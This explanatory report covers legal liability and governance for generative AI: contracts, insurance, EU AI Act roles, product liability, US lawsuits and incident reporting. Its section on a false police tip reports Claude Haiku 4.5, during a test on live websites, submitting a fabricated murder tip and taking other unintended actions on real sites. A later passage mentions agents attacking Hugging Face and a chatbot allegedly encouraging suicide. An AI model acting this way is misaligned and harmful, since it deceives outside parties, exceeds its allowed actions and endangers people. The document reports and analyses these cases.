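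*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. This fits both cases better than always holding the same party responsible. The proposal's weakness is that someone must establish all four, and the evidence is spread among companies that may not want to share it.

### How contracts move the risk

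Cobbe and colleagues describe how developers use standard contracts to keep control while avoiding responsibility. The contracts let them set the terms of use, change or withdraw a service at will, and disclaim liability for what happens when customers use it. Small customers usually have to accept these terms as they are.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 followed this pattern. Both offered the service without a promise that its answers would be accurate, and both generally limited the company's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the association paid £200 a month, the limit would be:

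12 × £200 = £2,400

Rehousing the lodger and paying his legal costs could easily exceed that, and the association would have to cover the rest. The lodger never signed the contract, so the limit would not normally bind him. Whether he has a claim against the developer depends on the law of liability.

Usage policies can shift more of the risk onto the deployer. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited tailored legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's required a qualified professional to review legal guidance before it reached consumers. If telling a tenant how much notice to give counts as legal advice, the association would probably breach both policies by letting its assistant answer unsupervised at night. The developer could then cite that breach as well as its own disclaimer.

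Copyright is the main exception, because developers accept some of the risk. In the same 2025 terms, both companies promised to defend paying business customers against certain intellectual property claims over the service and its outputs, and to cover the resulting costs. This indemnity would help if the assistant reproduced a memorised passage from a novel, but not against the lodger's claim, which has nothing to do with copyright.

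Neither indemnity covered a customer who should have known that an output was infringing, and both excluded certain claims arising from outputs the customer had modified or from material it had supplied. OpenAI's also excluded customers who had switched off or ignored its safety features. Many deployers edit outputs or add their own documents, so they need to check whether they are still covered.

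A contract does not always settle a company's legal role. Under EU data protection law, a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data and has most of the duties, while a "processor" follows the controller's instructions. Cobbe and colleagues say developers tend to describe themselves as processors even when they use customers' data to improve their own services. The EU's highest court has consistently given more weight to the facts than to such labels, but a customer or regulator must first challenge the label.

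### What insurers exclude and cover

A deployer's general business liability insurance may not cover the risk that the developer's contract leaves with it. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI claims from these policies by adding standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. The wording is optional, so two businesses with otherwise similar policies may have different protection.

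Some insurers sell separate cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's policy was designed to pay when a system performed worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

That kind of trigger works better for a silent update than for a single hallucination. If the association's assistant was expected to get 1% of answers wrong and still does, the lodger may have been affected by one of those errors, and the insurer could argue that the system performed as expected. To show that accuracy had fallen, the association would also need a dated test from before the fall.

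### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. Broadly, a provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. One organisation can be both. If the housing association built its assistant on another company's model and launched it under its own name, it would probably be the provider of the system, while the other company remained the provider of the model.

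The AI Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, mostly on the basis of their intended purpose. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, points out that general-purpose models disrupt this approach because they have no single purpose. The Act therefore gives the developers of these models separate duties. She also notes that the Act contains no rules on compensation.

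Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system, unless a contract allocates the duties differently
- modifies the system substantially, and it remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

Deciding who qualifies for public housing assistance is probably a high-risk use, while answering questions about notice periods probably is not. If the association bought a general chatbot and started using it to decide eligibility, it could become the provider of a high-risk system even if it didn't change the code.

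Cobbe and colleagues criticised this idea when the Act was still a draft, arguing that a customer in that position would have to meet training and testing requirements that only the original developer could satisfy, and might be tempted to pretend it had met them. The final Act partly addresses this objection by requiring the original provider to share information and give technical access. But that duty does not apply if the provider has clearly stated, for example in its terms of use, that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The customer could then have to meet the requirements without the provider's help.

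European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 set a different test for companies that retrain a general-purpose model. A company generally becomes the provider of the modified model if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning on a tenancy handbook would use a tiny fraction of that. Even if a company exceeds the threshold, its duties cover only its modification.

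Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Kaplan's experiments with medical questions showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model's advice harmful, and a company that did this fine-tuning could stay far below the computing threshold. The company might still have duties for the finished system, but these would be limited if the use were not high-risk.

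### Open-weight models

If the association downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own computers, it would be both host and deployer. It could keep the same version for years without a developer silently changing it, log every setting, and replay an answer much more reliably. But it would also have to install its own filters and find the model's faults itself.

The developer would lose the control that Cobbe and colleagues describe. It couldn't monitor use, suspend a customer or force anyone to install a corrected version. A licence can prohibit harmful uses, but the developer may never learn that someone has broken it.

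Developers who lose control of a model after release are still responsible for the decisions they made before release. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues argue that when a company uses a general model for a specific task and causes harm, the model's creator may be partly to blame for failing to specify the model's intended use. Similarly, the AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties but still requires a copyright policy and a summary of training content. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

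### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip included the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", as quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields blank.

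Anthropic had developed the model and set it the task, and no deployer or outside user was involved, so the many-hands problem barely arose. Putting all the blame on the model would be a mistake, one that Nissenbaum calls the scapegoat barrier. People at Anthropic designed a test that let the model act on random live websites, and such a test can be expected to reach some where a false submission matters.

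The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The website's spam handling had kept it from detectives after Anthropic's own precautions failed to stop the model from sending it. The form gave no name or contact details, so the police would have had little chance of tracing the tip to Anthropic on their own.

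Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups the event with other cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites or servers. The company judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". It notified each government agency involved and restricted internet access during testing, and Fortune reports that it is also changing how it trains its models. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but outsiders depend on the company's own search and can't tell how many cases it missed.

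The AI Act's roles mostly concern models and systems that a company has put on the market or into use, so they fit awkwardly when an agent reaches outside organisations during a test. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, an interview about such incidents, the policy researcher Risto Uuk says several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the protection of people and businesses from these experiments. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

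## Who is legally liable when a generative model causes harm?

Regulators can fine a company under the EU's AI Act, but the Act does not compensate anyone. To be compensated, a person such as the lodger has to sue under other kinds of law, most of which judges and legislators developed for careless people, faulty goods and printed statements. These laws differ in what the injured person, called the claimant, has to prove.

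### Four kinds of claim

The details vary by country, but most claims over a model's output take one of these forms:

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Where a generative model makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused the loss | The evidence of carelessness is in the company's own tests and records |
| Strict product liability | A product was defective and the defect caused damage, whether or not anyone was careless | A court may treat an answer as information, or a known error rate as normal |
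| Negligent misrepresentation | The defendant carelessly said something false, and the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost by it | Warnings that answers may be wrong make reliance look less reasonable |
| Defamation | The defendant told someone else a damaging falsehood about the claimant, usually with some degree of fault | Each user may see a different answer, and nobody chose the words |

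American judges sometimes test for reasonable care by comparing costs, an approach that comes from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability *P* of a loss multiplied by its size *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose each conversation about lodgers has a 0.2% chance of leading to a wrongful eviction that costs £3,000. Over 2,000 conversations, the expected loss is 2,000 × 0.002 × £3,000 = £12,000. If ordinary software could supply the right notice period for £2,000, the housing association should have used it. But the claimant needs the 0.2% figure to make this argument, which he can't get without logs or repeated tests.

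Varying outputs also make it hard to prove causation. Suppose a careless update raises the rate of dangerous answers from 1% to 1.5%. The share of dangerous answers due to the update is:

(1.5 − 1) / 1.5 ≈ 33%

Civil courts normally ask whether the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. Every claimant could therefore lose, even though the update caused a third of the dangerous answers. If the rate of dangerous answers had risen to 4%, the update would have caused 75% of them, and each claimant would have a much better case.

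The lodger's simplest claim is probably against the tenant, who gave him too little notice. She could then try to recover the money from the association for misrepresentation, because it told her seven days' notice was enough and she relied on that answer. A direct claim by the lodger against the association or the developer would be harder, because he never saw the answer and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

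### Bad advice and false accusations

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) closely resembles the tenant's claim. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket, but another page of the website said he could not. Air Canada refused to give him the reduction.

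British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the customer C$812.02, including interest and fees. It rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

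Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, so he didn't need to show how the chatbot worked. A claim against a deployer for what its chatbot told a customer can therefore avoid much of the problem of opaque models. However, the decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have been generative, since the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) shows how much harder a defamation claim can be. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as someone accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that this was wrong and never published it. In May 2025, a trial court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds:

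- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and what he already knew about the lawsuit.
- Walters had not shown negligence, or the higher degree of fault that US law requires when the claimant is a public figure.
- He had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

The first and third grounds depend heavily on who read the answer. A claimant would have a much stronger case if an employer had believed a similar falsehood and withdrawn a job offer. The second ground would be harder to overcome, because the judge did not accept that releasing a system known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. A later claimant would probably need evidence that the developer should have taken a specific precaution, such as acting on an earlier complaint about the same falsehood.

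Other disputes have ended without a ruling. In August 2025, Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck, who had sued because its chatbot falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It counts software as a product and covers products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, but Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. Companies and claimants may therefore disagree about which law covers a chatbot released in 2025 and updated many times since.

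Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) points out that a company that builds such software into its own commercial product can still be liable for the defects.

**Who can be sued.** The directive gives the claimant several possible defendants:

| Defendant | When it is liable |
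|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the finished product, including a company that puts its own name on it | When the product is defective and causes damage |
| Manufacturer of a component | When the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer had built it in or agreed to its use |
| Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it | When the manufacturer did not control the change |
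| Importer or authorised representative | When the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Distributor, and some online marketplaces | When nobody can identify a liable company in the EU and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request |

If the housing association were in an EU country and launched the assistant under its own name, it would probably count as the manufacturer, and the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component. A claimant can recover the full amount from any liable company. A contract cannot limit what the companies owe an injured person, so a developer's cap of 12 months' fees would not apply to that claim. A third party's mistake does not reduce the compensation either.

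A component's developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU over their AI models*, warns that a small business may have to pay for a defect in a large supplier's model. The business can normally try to recover the money from the supplier, but developers may ask customers to waive that right. The directive expressly allows such waivers for small makers of software components, and Bertuzzi says they could become standard across the industry.

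Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a product was probably safe when they supplied it. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. For example, a company whose June update made its chatbot defective could not rely on good test results from March.

Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform told Bertuzzi that this idea of control doesn't fit the nature of software, which customers use in many ways and developers keep changing. The objection is weak for a hosted chatbot, because the developer can change or withdraw it at any time. It is stronger for a model that customers have downloaded, since the developer can't make them install a correction.

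Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers would have trouble using it for hallucination, which they have studied and warned about for years, but it could help with a failure that researchers had not yet recognised. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude this defence.

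The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It also covers financial losses that result from any of these, such as lost wages after an injury. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes.

Gibson Dunn explains that these rules do not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy. The lodger would therefore have no claim for the cost of finding a new room, even if the assistant was plainly defective. He might have one if the eviction caused a recognised psychological illness. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses.

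This is a large gap for generative AI, because a biased hiring tool mostly deprives people of jobs and a hallucinated answer often costs them money. People can still sue under other laws, including discrimination and data protection law, but without the directive's help with evidence.

In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that inaccurate advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the information was separate from the physical paper. The column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt.

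AI companies could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. Bertuzzi reports this argument but points out that *Krone* concerned a simpler case, and that a model could count as a service on which a larger product depends. The newspaper comparison seems weakest for software sold to give medical advice, since the product's function is to give safe advice. It is more persuasive for a general chatbot that summarises an inaccurate web page.

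If a symptom-checking chatbot tells a patient with heatstroke to rest at home and the delay in treatment injures her, she must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. The directive's rules on evidence and presumptions make this easier.

She first presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the conversation and her medical records. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If she has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

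If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. She would not need to reproduce the exact answer or explain how the weights produced it, so the company loses much of the advantage of opacity.

One weakness is that a company has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a host that keeps few logs may have little to hand over. Michot and Kristensen note that the directive does not define a failure to disclose, so national courts will have to decide whether missing records count against the company.

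The directive also does not specify how much error makes software defective. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", and the law professor Andrew Tettenborn asked Bertuzzi what people should expect from a program that learns by itself. Christiane Wendehorst, also a law professor, called the rule on excessive difficulty a "loose cannon" because nobody can predict how courts will apply it. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for that rule, according to Reed Smith, and courts may have to decide whether EU law allows the change.

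Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) adds Slovakia. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December.

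At least five of the 27 countries have finished writing the directive into national law, but Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania still had only drafts in Wolf Theiss' late-2026 tracker. The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so a claimant generally cannot enforce it directly against a company until national law contains the new rules.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

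In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which could have covered some of the losses the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It would have helped people who sued for negligence or other fault under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the system's output. Claimants could have used these rules when suing over financial loss or discrimination if national law allowed compensation for it.

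The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026, the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split over whether to bring it back. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, some of which are not yet in force.

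Kokalari's reply doesn't answer the main objection, because preventing some accidents does not compensate the people injured in the others. It is a reason to wait and see what the new product rules achieve before adding to them. The centre-right is also less united than it appears in the debate. In the interview by Jahangir, Risto Uuk lists Axel Voss, a centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law after the summer's incidents with AI agents.

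Liability rules might even get some support from industry. Stanciuc writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Injury lawsuits in the United States

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on the invented characters that users talk to on Character.AI, and that the service's design was unsafe for children.

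In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the output was protected speech. Garcia could also pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component.

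A judge deciding a request to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or had caused the death. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement ended her case without a trial or an appeal on the legal questions.

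*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar issues about a general-purpose chatbot. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025 after he died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from seeking help, and that OpenAI released the GPT-4o model without enough safety testing. OpenAI denies causing his death. It argues that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to sources of help and that he violated its terms by bypassing its safeguards.

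The parents can base their product claim on more than a single bad answer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which could help the parents argue that the design was defective. They would still have to connect that weakness to their son's death, and OpenAI can point to other causes.

The number of suits has grown quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia brought eight of them, in separate state courts. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

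The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of violence and suicide, and the collection of children's data without proper consent. They also cite OpenAI's own account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. No court has yet found these allegations true.

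A deception claim has a practical advantage over a claim about one conversation because it concerns what OpenAI told the public. The states can compare the company's safety statements with its internal records and do not have to argue that ChatGPT's output is a product. They may still have to prove that particular statements were misleading, and a general assurance that a product is trustworthy can be hard to disprove.

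| Case | What it has produced |
|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | A small-claims ruling for the customer |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A trial court's ruling for OpenAI |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A preliminary ruling that most claims could continue, then a settlement |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Allegations, which OpenAI denies |
| Eight state attorneys general v. OpenAI | Allegations |

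### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects a forum from liability for most of its users' posts. A service loses this protection for material that it helped to create or develop.

A developer could argue that its model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to a user's request. This is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page, but much less plausible for Walters, because no web page had accused him of embezzlement and the model composed the accusation itself. Section 230's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that the law should not cover generative AI, but their view does not bind the courts. Neither OpenAI in *Walters* nor Character Technologies in its request to dismiss *Garcia* relied on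 Section 230.

The free-speech defence rests on the First Amendment to the US Constitution. A program has no right to speak, but Character Technologies argued that its users have a right to receive what the program writes. Developers can also argue that they make editorial choices when they train a model to answer in a certain way. But nobody at the company chose or knew the particular words, and the First Amendment does not protect every harmful statement. Defamation law, for example, already allows people to sue over some false statements.

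In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify edible mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in the book, partly because liability could discourage authors from sharing information. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A symptom checker seems closer to the charts and a chatbot that writes stories seems closer to the book, but a general-purpose system can both assess symptoms and write stories.

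No US appellate court appears to have decided:

- whether Section 230 protects text that a model composes
- whether such text is protected speech, and whose speech it is
- whether a general-purpose chatbot is a product, and its model a component
- whose state of mind matters in a defamation claim when no person chose the words

The EU's Court of Justice has yet to decide how *Krone* applies to software that gives advice, or what error rate makes such software defective. It can't answer these questions under the new directive until a case reaches it, which will probably take years.

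### Federal inquiries and bills

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for an injured person to sue. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The FTC issued these orders under its power to study an industry and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

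In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC can use a subpoena to obtain internal records that a private claimant might take years to get, but a subpoena is not a finding that either company did anything wrong.

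Two Senate bills from 2025 would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish a model card and other specifications. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

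### Strict liability, negligence or safe harbours

The first argument for strict liability is that the developer is better able than the injured person to detect and prevent a defect. The developer has the training records and test results, while the injured person may have only a screenshot. Making companies pay for harm also gives them a reason to protect people who are not their customers, who suffered most of the harm in the incidents Li and colleagues studied.

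Opponents of strict liability reply that developers would pay for harmful answers but receive little of the public benefit of useful ones. Developers might therefore refuse all medical questions, for example, even though many people would have received good advice. This is a serious objection to making developers pay for every error, but a weaker one to the EU's rules, which require a defect and exclude purely financial loss. However, the more a court excuses unavoidable errors when deciding what counts as a defect, the closer strict liability comes to negligence.

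A negligence rule gives companies a reason to take care, and judges can adapt it to very different uses. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected known faults would not have to pay for an error that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. But the claimant must find out what the company did and what others would have done. Developers also set much of the standard, since courts often look at normal practice in an industry. Courts could order disclosure and presume fault when a company withholds its records, as the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have allowed in some cases. This would address much of the problem, but a person injured despite reasonable care would still receive nothing.

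A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets specified conditions. Supporters argue that it gives developers certainty and rewards them for testing and disclosure. It could particularly help small companies, which can't afford years of litigation to find out what reasonable care means. The strongest objection is that a company can satisfy a checklist without making its system safe. For example, developers write their own model cards, and a card can omit the failure that later hurts someone.

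The case for strict liability is therefore strongest for physical and serious psychological injury, where the harm is grave and the claimant can rarely examine the system. Negligence is a better fit for financial losses from wrong information, especially in claims against a deployer that knew the right answer. A safe harbour would be easier to justify if it required independent tests and protected a company only from punitive damages, which courts add to punish misconduct. The injured person would still receive compensation, and the developer would still have a reason to test.

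## Which governance measures answer which failures?

A lawsuit can compensate the lodger only after he has lost his room. Other governance measures aim to prevent a failure or help someone notice it sooner. They depend on an overseer (a regulator, an auditor or the deployer) getting the right information from whoever holds it.

| Failure | What an overseer needs | Who holds it | Measure that would supply it | Rule that requires it | Main gap |
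|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Results by language, group and type of conversation | Developer (tests), deployer (logs) | Tests with real users, then monitoring | EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Most chatbots are not high-risk |
| False statements | Error rate on the actual task | Deployer, which knows the right answers | Task-specific tests | EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | No general accuracy rule |
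| Bias | Outcomes for each group | Deployer, if it records groups | Matched applications, selection rates | Discrimination law, New York City's hiring audits, later the EU high-risk rules | Results go out of date |
| Non-determinism | Spread of answers over many runs, and the answer one person got | Deployer and host | Repeated tests and logs | EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | No set number of runs |
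| Silent updates | What changed, and when | Developer and host | Version labels and dated notices | EU duty to keep model documentation current | Prompts, filters and routing |
| Untraceable data | Sources, versions and licences | Developer and data suppliers | Public summaries, confidential records | EU AI Act, California's AB 2013 | Too general to trace one answer |
| Unclear liability | Who controlled the part that failed | Every company in the chain | Logs, and court orders to disclose them | EU product liability rules, from 9 December 2026 | Purely financial loss |

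Four of the seven rows rely wholly or partly on EU rules that do not apply yet. The housing association's assistant probably won't count as high-risk even when they do, so none of these rules would make the association check its notice periods. Its main legal reason to do so is that the tenant could sue for bad advice.

No rule in the table sets a general limit on false statements, and such a limit would be hard to write for a system with no fixed purpose. Since August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to tell users they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The tenant can't learn from that notice how often the assistant is wrong, and the association might even use it to argue that she should have checked the answer.

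The last row depends on the others, since a court can't order a company to disclose records it never kept. A rule requiring companies to keep logs would therefore help injured people as well as auditors.

### NIST's generative AI profile

The US government's general guide to these risks is a profile within NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a federal agency that develops measurements and standards. The profile defines 12 risks and suggests actions for each. It offers one possible way to group them, in which data privacy appears three times:

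| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Technical faults | False statements ("confabulation"), dangerous or violent recommendations, data privacy, untraceable components and data, harmful bias |
| Misuse by people | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, data privacy, over-reliance and similar problems between people and AI, abusive images, disinformation, cyberattacks |
| Effects on society | Data privacy, environmental damage, intellectual property |

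None of the 12 definitions mentions unannounced changes to a model or different answers to the same question, so a deployer that used the list as a checklist could miss these two failures from the first table. NIST acknowledges that risks are harder to estimate without visibility into training data, but a voluntary guide can't require developers to supply that information.

NIST wrote the profile under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The profile was always voluntary, so the revocation changed little for companies that use it. In July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the wider framework, topics that overlap with three of the profile's 12 risks.

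Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can cite substantial compliance with the profile in its defence.

### What the EU requires now

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, give information to regulators and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a training summary. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. About a dozen suppliers have models above that threshold, according to inno³'s *Open source and AI*.

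The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these duties, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can request documents, test models, demand corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

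The AI Office may have too few people to use these powers widely. Before enforcement began, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties. Developers that sign it agree to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle" (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*) and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. They can rely on the Code to show how they comply, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that they do.

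The Code also addresses the problem of many hands within a company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. The developer must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements should make it easier to find who is responsible within the developer, but they do not settle how the developer, the host and the deployer share responsibility.

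Responsibility is also divided among regulators. The AI Office supervises a chatbot when one company made both the chatbot and its model. A national authority would normally supervise the housing association's assistant, while the AI Office would supervise the model inside it. If nobody knew which part caused an error, the two regulators would have to combine their information.

The European Commission has opened a confidential channel through which companies that build on a model can report its developer. The association could use it if it suspected the developer of breaking the rules. Whistleblowers also have a tool, and they may be the only people able to report a fault that does not show in a model's answers.

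### What the EU has postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and access to public services. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The duties include risk management, data governance, logging and human oversight (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

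The postponed rules match the failures in the first table better than any other part of the Act. The regulation describes them as addressing "bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy" and a lack of transparency. It attributes the delay to the fact that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. A company can't easily prove that it meets an accuracy requirement before anyone has agreed how to measure accuracy. But until the rules apply, people who apply for jobs or benefits go without the protection.

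Some systems will stay outside the rules for longer. A hiring tool already on the market in December 2027 will be exempt until its design changes significantly, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Silent updates therefore create a legal problem as well as a technical one. If the developer replaces the model inside an exempt hiring tool, someone has to notice and decide whether the change is significant. An employer that doesn't know about the replacement could wrongly assume the tool is still exempt.

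Companies will also need a plan for monitoring high-risk systems after release. The EU no longer intends to require a single template and will instead publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. Companies can then fit their plans to their own systems, but regulators may find the plans harder to compare.

### Who must report an incident

Several laws now require companies to tell a regulator when something serious goes wrong:

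| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models that have signed it | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
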